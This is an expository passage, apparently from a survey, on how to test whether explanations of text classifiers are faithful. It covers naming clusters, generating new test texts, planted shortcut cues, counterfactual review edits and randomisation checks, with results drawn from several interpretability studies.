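The researchers withhold the classifier's predicted label from the language model because, when they included it, the language model wrote an explanation connecting the review, the cluster and the label, whether or not the label was right. A faithful explanation has to account for the classifier's mistakes too, so explaining a wrong label isn't itself a fault. But the language model might have justified any label it was given. One could check by showing it a label that the classifier didn't predict. If it connects the cluster to that label just as fluently, its explanation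 contains no information about the classifier.

Four annotators rated LACOAT's output for 50 texts. The table gives the number of texts for which the combined answer was favourable.

| Question | Classifier right (28 texts) | Classifier wrong (22 texts) | All 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the cluster help you understand the prediction? | 27 | 17 | 44 |
| Does the description help you understand it? | 16 | 1 | 17 |
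| Does the description fit the cluster? | 17 | 5 | 22 |

The annotators judged the description accurate for fewer than half of the texts. The description made no difference to their understanding in 29 cases and hindered it in four. These classifiers are normally right about 95% of the time, but the sample contains a far higher share of mistakes. For everyday predictions, the share of accurate descriptions would probably be closer to the 61% (17 out of 28) in the first column.

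When the classifier was wrong, the language model mostly described the sentences as unrelated, which may sometimes have been true. In one example, the classifier labelled a negative review as positive, and the review fell in a cluster of sentences with mixed opinions. In another, from a part-of-speech tagging task, the cluster contained nouns and adjectives but was wrongly described as all nouns.

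The examples helped the annotators much more often than the description did, so an analyst who publishes a rule should probably print some examples from the cluster next to its name. But the annotators could compare the description only with the examples they saw. "Reviews that criticise the acting" might fit five sentences from a cluster even if most of the cluster's other sentences criticise something else.

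### Writing new texts to test a name

A more direct test treats the name as a prediction about texts that nobody has clustered yet. The analyst writes some texts that fit the name and some near misses, which resemble them but don't fit, then runs all of them through the network and counts how many enter the cluster. The results for a cluster named "refund complaints" might look like this (the numbers are invented):

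| New texts | Should they enter? | Texts that enter |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints about refunds | Yes | 19 of 20 |
| Thanks for a quick refund | No | 2 of 20 |
| Complaints about rude staff | No | 17 of 20 |
| Recipes | No | 0 of 20 |

The name is too narrow, and "complaints" would be better. Only the third row shows this. An analyst who compared the cluster only with recipes would have found 19 out of 20 for the cluster and zero for the recipes, and concluded that the name was excellent.

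The near misses should include texts that the classifier labels the same way as the fitting ones. Otherwise a cluster of all kinds of negative reviews could be mistaken for a cluster of complaints. The analyst should also run some real members of the cluster through the same procedure to see what score a perfect name could get, and compare. This matters because the mapping itself can be wrong. LACOAT's mapper, for example, often picks the wrong cluster in the last layer.

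GloVE, which checks a name only against the phrases it summarises, includes no test of this kind. The closest published results concern the features of sparse autoencoders, which respond to a text more or less strongly instead of containing it or not. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, had a language model write texts from a feature's name and compared them with random texts from a large collection:

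clarity = |2 · P(a new text activates the feature more strongly than a random text) − 1|

Clarity is 1 if the new texts always activate the feature more strongly than the comparison texts, and 0 if they do so no more often than chance. A second score, responsiveness, applies the same formula to existing texts, which a language model sorts by whether they fit the name. Puri and colleagues scored 1,000 features from Gemma-2-2B, using names they produced themselves and names published on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features.

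| Source of the names | Features in the autoencoder | Clarity (new texts) | Responsiveness (existing texts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puri and colleagues | 16,000 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Puri and colleagues | 65,000 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Neuronpedia | 16,000 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Neuronpedia | 65,000 | 0.29 | 0.64 |

A clarity of 0.57 means that a new text scores higher than a random one roughly 79% of the time, and 0.29 means roughly 65%, where chance is 50%. These are poor results for such an easy comparison. Showing the language model 50 examples of a feature instead of five raised clarity only from 0.56 to 0.60.

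The names also did worse on new texts than on existing ones in every row. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, since responsiveness leaves out borderline texts. But one feature shows how a real gap can arise. It responds to the expression "under someone's belt", and its name is just "belt". The existing texts that activate it contain the word, so the name seems to fit. But someone who writes new texts about belts will write about trousers, and those texts won't activate the feature.

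Puri and colleagues also amplified each feature and checked whether the model then wrote more about the named concept. Average scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. A name based on what activates a feature may therefore be a poor guide to how the feature affects the output, which is what a rule's reader most wants to know.

Random texts correspond to the recipes in the invented example. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) makes the comparison even easier by having a language model write neutral sentences on an unrelated topic. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) comes closer to near misses, because its harder comparison uses texts in which a similar feature is active but the named one isn't. But these are existing texts, and a language model guesses from the name whether the feature is active. A full test would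 use new texts, as *FADE* does, and comparisons this hard.

### When no name would fit

If texts that fit a cluster's name fall outside the cluster, the problem may be the cluster rather than the name. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, separate the two problems by testing a feature without using its name. They show a language model 15 texts that activate the feature, ask it for ten similar texts, and count how many of those also activate the feature.

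Of 1,347 features that had scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of interpretability, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. People judged 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from real examples of it, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it. So these features respond to some texts but not to others that look the same to a human reader. These 82 features are only about 6% of the total, but Tian and colleagues had already excluded most of the autoencoder's features, including rare ones, which probably removed many difficult cases.

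In preliminary tests, the new texts were less likely to activate the feature when its automatic description was added to the examples. Tian and colleagues think the descriptions were sometimes too general. An analyst can check a cluster's name in the same way, by comparing texts modelled on the cluster's members with texts written from its name. If only the texts modelled on members fall into the cluster, the name needs changing. If neither kind does, a better name won't help.

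In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) sort such failures by their source. The naming model may have missed a shared spelling pattern or context, or the feature may respond to texts with nothing in common. Two features may also split one concept arbitrarily, with each responding to some mathematical terms and not others. Each feature looks fine on its own because all its examples are mathematical. Clustering can easily split a concept in the same way when the analyst asks for 400 clusters. If two clusters divide the complaints at random, the name "complaints" will fit every member of both, but each cluster will receive only about half of any new complaints.

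Kim and colleagues worry mainly that language models now both write the names and grade them. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a text classification study, the same Gemini model describes each feature and then tests the description by guessing how strongly 50 existing documents activate it. The graders also make mistakes. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) re-examined 100 descriptions that a language model had scored zero and found that only 27.7% were errors by the model that wrote them. In other cases, the grader had misjudged the description, or the published name it used as the standard was vague or wrong. One such name referred to technical terms, although the feature responded to phrases like "rather than".

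The network determines which new texts enter the cluster, so no language model has to grade the name. Someone still has to read the texts to confirm that they fit the name and that the near misses don't.

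## Tests on classifiers whose decision rule is known

A cluster can have an accurate name even if the classifier doesn't use it to make decisions. Deletion and removal tests should reveal this, but a rule could score low because either the rule or the test is flawed. With an ordinary classifier there is no way to tell which, because nobody knows how it reaches its labels.

Researchers can test an explanation by building a classifier whose decision rule they know. They plant a cue in the training texts, such as a nonsense word that appears only in texts labelled "negative", and check that the classifier has learned to follow it. Then they see whether the explanation mentions the cue.

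### Planted words

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, worked out a procedure of this kind for text classifiers. They used it on methods that score individual words, but it would also work for cluster rules. They added invented words to the vocabulary (call them "zib", "wug" and "dax") and built three types of shortcut from them:

- **Single word:** "zib" means negative and "wug" means positive.
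- **Word in context:** "zib" and "wug" have these meanings only if "dax" is also in the text.
- **Ordered pair:** "zib" and "wug" are both in the text, and whichever comes first gives the label.

They made each planted text by inserting the words at random positions in a real text and setting its label according to the shortcut. The planted texts made the training set 20% larger. For the two-word shortcuts, they also put single invented words into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that the model couldn't treat every text with an invented word as a special case.

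They then checked that the models had learned the shortcuts. On new planted texts, BERT models trained with a shortcut gave the right label at least 99.7% of the time, which shows that they follow the shortcut. Models trained only on the original texts were right 50% of the time, which shows that nothing else in the planted texts indicates the label.

Fidelity would be a poor test of whether an explanation had found the shortcut. If one text in six contains the planted shortcut, rules that matched the model on every ordinary text and guessed on the rest would have a fidelity of about 92%. Bastings and colleagues measured precision instead, which here means the share of planted words among the top-scoring words. They used the top word for the single-word shortcut and the top two for the others. The table gives their results on sentences from film reviews for BERT and the LSTM, an older type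 of network that reads a text word by word.

| Method | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: order | LSTM: single | LSTM: context | LSTM: order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | .99 | .99 | 1.00 | .95 | .50 | .51 |
| Gradient, mean | .41 | .44 | .42 | .28 | .23 | .28 |
| Gradient × input | .29 | .58 | .31 | 1.00 | .76 | .92 |
| LIME | .98 | .88 | .77 | 1.00 | .84 | .85 |

Gradient methods measure how much the output changes when each of the numbers representing a word changes slightly. The methods in the first two rows differ only in how they combine these measurements into one score. Taking the length of the vector they form works almost perfectly for BERT, while averaging them works badly, probably because positive and negative values cancel out.

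The results don't carry over from one case to another. The length-based score is nearly perfect for BERT but finds only half of the planted words when an LSTM uses two of them. Multiplying the gradient by the input works well for the LSTM and badly for BERT. An analyst testing cluster rules should therefore plant cues in the same type of network as the one under audit and try more than single words. These figures come from a single training run, so small differences between them mean little.

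### Checking that the model follows the cue

If the model hasn't learned the planted cue, a faithful explanation should leave it out. Other studies have been less thorough than Bastings and colleagues were in checking whether the model learned the cue.

Zhang and colleagues tested DISCO, their method for finding rules about word sequences, by planting phrases such as "ten nine eight seven" in 20% or 80% of the training texts. Either 60% or 90% of the texts with a phrase had the same label. DISCO found the phrases when both percentages were high, except in SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews. But Zhang and colleagues took DISCO's own results as evidence that the models had learned the phrases, so they can't tell whether DISCO missed a phrase in SST-2 or the model had ignored it. A model might reasonably ignore a phrase that predicts the label only 60% of the time, but the test still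 lowers DISCO's score for leaving that phrase out.

Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024), in *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers*, planted three rules in a collection of text messages. They labelled all French messages as spam, short messages with a question mark as spam, and messages with four digits in a row as legitimate. They checked the model separately and found that it gave the planted label to 83%, 85% and 92% of the relevant test messages, respectively, and concluded that it had learned all three rules. However, about one French message in six still got the other label, and an explanation that left out French would be correct for those messages.

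### Reviews edited one aspect at a time

Because planted words are artificial, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) used real restaurant reviews in *CEBaB*. They paid people to rewrite 2,299 reviews, changing only one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) in each version. The edits brought the collection to 15,089 texts. Five people then judged each text, and in 99% of the edits the majority agreed that the aspect had changed as intended.

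No one knows the decision rule of a classifier trained on these reviews, but the effect of each aspect is easy to measure. If x is a review and x′ is the version with different food, the effect is

effect = f(x′) − f(x)

where f gives the classifier's probabilities. Suppose the probability of "positive" is 0.80 for a review that praises the lobster and 0.30 for the version that criticises it. The effect is −0.50, and an explanation that predicts −0.45 is off by 0.05.

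The edits also separate facts about the reviews from facts about the classifier. The table shows how many stars a review gains on average when an aspect changes from negative to positive, according to human readers and to a BERT classifier.

| Aspect | Human readers | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues see a good match, and the order is the same, but service affects BERT's predictions about 45% more strongly than it affects people's ratings. An explanation based on human ratings would be plausible but would understate the effect of service on the classifier.

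None of the explanation methods Abraham and colleagues tested clearly beat a simple baseline. To predict how better food would change the classifier's output, the baseline finds another real review with the desired combination of aspects, runs the classifier on it and subtracts the output for the original review. Iterative nullspace projection, the removal method from amnesic probing, did equally well at predicting the direction of the effect. Abraham and colleagues suggest that both do well because they work directly with the original model. The baseline also had an advantage because it used predicted labels for every aspect, while several of the other methods did not.

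Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, criticise this benchmark for its short texts, its small number of aspects and its reliance on human editors, whose rewrites only approximate what a diner would have written after a different meal. They instead start from a causal model of how facts about a person, such as education and experience, depend on each other. A language model turns each set of facts into a text. To edit a text, they change one fact, recompute the facts that depend on it and have the language model write the text again with everything else fixed. The three datasets cover CVs, disease detection and workplace violence.

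They also propose a less strict measure, order-faithfulness, which is how often an explanation correctly ranks the effects of two changes. If changing a candidate's experience affects the label more than changing their gender, the explanation should give experience the higher score, whatever scale it uses. The best methods again looked for similar texts, this time among those the language model had already written, and compared them by the hidden states of a model trained on the same dataset. Even these methods could be improved a lot.

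An analyst could apply either test to a cluster rule. If the rule is "food complaint means negative", the analyst edits out the food complaint and checks whether the label changes as the rule predicts. Like deletion, this tests how the classifier responds to the text, not whether it uses the cluster in its computation.

### A red or blue patch

Kroeger and Bindschaedler planted a cue in small photographs of cats and dogs to test cluster paths, which describe an input by the cluster it falls into at each of several layers. In 90% of the training pictures, they added a red patch to cats and a blue patch to dogs. The other pictures seem to have received patches of random colours.

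The network's accuracy was 96.5% on test pictures made in the same way but only 54% when all the patch colours were random. This is strong evidence that it had learned to follow the patch, because a network that used only the patch colour would be right about 95% of the time on the first set (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5) and 50% on the second.

The paths divided the pictures almost perfectly by colour. Three paths covered 9,997 of 10,000 pictures:

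| Path | Pictures | Cats | Dogs | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 → 1 → 1 → 1 | 4,578 | 52 | 4,526 | 4,576 blue |
| 1 → 0 → 0 → 0 | 4,572 | 4,531 | 41 | 4,567 red |
| 1 → 0 → 0 → 2 | 847 | 416 | 431 | mixed colours |

This confirms that cluster paths can expose a cue that the network actually uses. Anyone who looked at the pictures on the first two paths would notice the patches and have good reason to distrust the network. This is useful because the problem could not be seen from the network's accuracy of 96.5%.

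But a single dominant cue is an easy case. The patch is a conspicuous block of colour that predicts the label and determines nearly everything the network does, so almost any way of grouping the pictures would probably have revealed it. The nearest-neighbour method and the gradient methods that Kroeger and Bindschaedler ran for comparison also found it.

The second and third paths are identical in the first three layers, so the clusters there separate blue patches from other colours but don't distinguish red from green. Only the last layer separates those two, and it holds the network's scores for the two labels, so its three clusters may just be confident dog predictions, confident cat predictions and uncertain ones.

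The experiment also lacks a control in which the pictures contain the patch but the network doesn't use it. Kroeger and Bindschaedler could have trained a second network on pictures whose patch colours were unrelated to the animal. If its paths had also divided by colour, the method would have been picking up whatever was most visible.

### Four combinations of encoding and use

A complete test covers all four combinations of whether the hidden states under study encode a cue and whether the classifier uses that cue to predict the label.

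| | Used for the label | Not used for the label |
|---|---|---|
| **Encoded** | The explanation should name the cue | The explanation should leave it out |
| **Not encoded** | The explanation should name the cue, but clusters of these states will miss it | The explanation should leave it out |

The coloured patch and the planted words both belong in the top left, where the classifier stores a feature and uses it. An explanation method that names every feature it can find would get a perfect score there. In the experiment by Bastings and colleagues, so would a method that only highlights words missing from the dictionary. Such methods fail in the top right, where the classifier stores a feature without using it, as the toy classifier does with length.

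**Encoded and used.** The analyst plants "zib" in negative reviews and trains the classifier as Bastings and colleagues did.

To build a classifier that encodes a word without using it, the analyst puts "zib" into equal numbers of positive and negative training reviews, so the word doesn't help predict the label. To make sure the network still encodes "zib", the analyst adds a second output that is trained to predict whether the word is in the text, then removes this output after training.

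The analyst should verify that this model encodes "zib" and that its predictions don't depend on it. A probe should be able to detect "zib" from the hidden states of new texts. Adding or removing "zib" should change the classifier's probabilities by no more than a small margin chosen in advance. This test should include borderline reviews, where even a weak influence would show, and reviews with the other important cues removed, in case the classifier uses "zib" as a backup. Swapping the part of the hidden state that encodes "zib" between texts should also make no difference.

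**Not encoded and not used.** The easiest way to produce this case is to choose a cue that never reaches the network. For example, some versions of BERT convert all text to lower case, so they can't distinguish "REFUND" from "refund". If an explanation of such a model includes capital letters as a factor, that factor must have come from the texts, not the model.

A cue can be **used but not encoded** in the layer that the analyst has clustered, although any cue that affects the label must be encoded somewhere in the network. With the ordered-pair shortcut, for example, an early layer may represent both words before any single hidden state encodes their order. Clusters from that layer would not reveal the shortcut, even though the labels depend on it.

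The texts used to build the rules matter as much as the training texts. Suppose the analyst gives both encoded models the same 100 reviews, in which "zib" appears in 45 of the 50 negative ones and five of the 50 positive ones. If both models label every review correctly, the rule "zib means negative" has a fidelity of 90% for each, although only one of them uses "zib". Because the texts and predicted labels are the same, any difference between the two explanations must come from the models.

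A method's score should depend both on how often it names the cue for models that use it and on how often it does so for models that don't. If those rates are 95% and 90%, naming the cue is almost no evidence that a model uses it. A method with rates of 70% and 5% misses more cues, but when it does name one, that is much stronger evidence of use.

### Ten fields, at most four of them used

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the top-right cell on a large scale. The researchers trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to answer yes or no according to randomly generated decision trees. In one scenario, the question is whether to buy a car. Each input describes ten fields, such as colour and horsepower, but the tree uses only one to four of them. The researchers kept only models that followed their tree on more than 95% of new inputs.

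They then applied several tools for inspecting the model's internals and turned the results into a score for each field. The table shows how much of the variation in these scores was due to which field was being scored, and how much more was due to whether the rule used that field.

| Tool | Which field it is | Whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient | 5.3% | 19.0% |
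| Logit lens | 46.8% | 2.3% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 32.9% | 0.2% |

The logit lens applies the model's output step to its hidden states to see which words they suggest. Its scores differ a lot between fields but hardly depend on whether the rule uses those fields. If "colour" scores highly, it tends to do so even in models that ignore colour. Relevance patching, which is related to the gradient method, is much better at identifying the fields the rule uses. It traces how the output depends on the input, while the logit lens only reads the hidden states. Clusters of hidden states are more like the logit lens in this respect, although Zhong and colleagues didn't test them.

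They also had GPT-5.1 guess each model's rule from ten examples, with or without a tool. For models not trained to explain themselves, the guessed rules matched the model's answers on new inputs (fidelity) 75.0% of the time without a tool and 79.7% with relevance patching. Relevance patching helped much more with identifying the right fields, raising the F1 score from 61.6% to 78.4%, so fidelity alone would have made it seem much less useful than it was.

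### Randomising the weights or the labels

An easier check, which doesn't require a planted cue, is to replace the classifier's learned numbers with random ones and build the explanation again. If the explanation stays the same, it can't depend on anything the model has learned. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* cites a 2018 finding by Adebayo and colleagues that some explanation methods give the same output after this change.

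An explanation can be easy to read without being faithful to the classifier. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. In many settings, the features scored about as well on automatic tests of interpretability as features from trained models. Even a random network gives similar inputs similar hidden states to some extent, so features or clusters can reflect patterns in the text that the network never learned to use.

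For cluster rules, the analyst should check the clusters and the rules separately. Word clusters built only from the texts do not change when the analyst randomises the classifier's weights. Clusters of hidden states also stay the same if the analyst randomises only the output layer, because that layer comes after the hidden states. The rules will usually change in both cases, but only because the classifier now gives different labels. A classifier with random weights may even give nearly every text the same label, and then the rules change simply because there is almost no variation in the labels to explain.

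Changing the labels can be more informative. The analyst trains a second classifier on the same reviews to predict something other than sentiment, such as the type of product. If the explanation is still mostly about complaints, it probably describes the reviews rather than the classifier. In a method like GloVE, where a language model writes reasons for each label, the analyst can also shuffle the judge's labels among the texts. If the rules barely change, they come from the language model and not from the judge.

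Failing these checks is a serious problem, but a rule can pass them without reflecting what the model uses. The toy rule "long means negative" would pass because it would disappear if the labels were random, even though the model ignores length.

### Planted cues and natural decisions

Real classifiers rarely decide based on one nonsense word such as "zib". They combine many weak cues, some spread over several sentences, so a method that finds "zib" could still miss the cues a classifier uses to label a real review a complaint.

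Zhong and colleagues accept that their decision trees are simpler than real behaviour, but argue that a method that does poorly in such a favourable setting is unlikely to succeed in a harder one. This makes failures more informative than successes. But a method can also fail for reasons specific to the planted rule. The sparse autoencoders in *Pando* came from a public collection made for Gemma before it was trained on the planted rules, so they may have had no features for those rules. Similarly, k-means might miss a single nonsense word but still find a broad category like complaints.

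Researchers can also test planted rules of increasing difficulty, which shows a method's limits more clearly than one easy case does. In *Pando*, the rules guessed with relevance patching matched the models 96.6% of the time when the planted tree used one field but only 60.8% when it used four, which isn't much better than guessing.

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) look for cues that ordinary training data already contain. Their main task is to judge how two sentences are related, for example whether one contradicts the other. In the training data, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present, but this doesn't show that a classifier uses the word. To find out, they have a language model remove a cue from the text while preserving the relation between the sentences. A small program confirms that the cue is gone, and a second language model checks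 that the relation is unchanged. If the classifier's probability for the label associated with the cue falls significantly, they count the cue as used.

The tests confirmed nine of ten cues for BERT but only six for RoBERTa, which ignored cues for contradiction that BERT used. Both models had learned from the same data, so analyzing the data alone could not have revealed this difference. RoBERTa's hidden states almost certainly encode a word like "never", which would make this a naturally occurring example of a cue that is encoded but not used.

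On film and sentence sentiment, they confirmed no cues. They call this the correct result, but nobody had planted cues there, so there is no known answer to compare it with. It has some indirect support, because retraining the last layer to rely less on the confirmed cues improved accuracy by up to 12.58 percentage points on a test designed to catch such shortcuts, while the same retraining didn't help with sentiment.

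The method also shares a weakness with deletion tests. When a text contains several cues, the language model normally removes them together, and each one gets credit for the fall in probability. Some of the nine cues confirmed for BERT may therefore have passed only because other cues were removed with them. Ravuru and Srivastava also ran a stricter version, in which they removed one cue and left the rest in place, on comments labelled as toxic or harmless.
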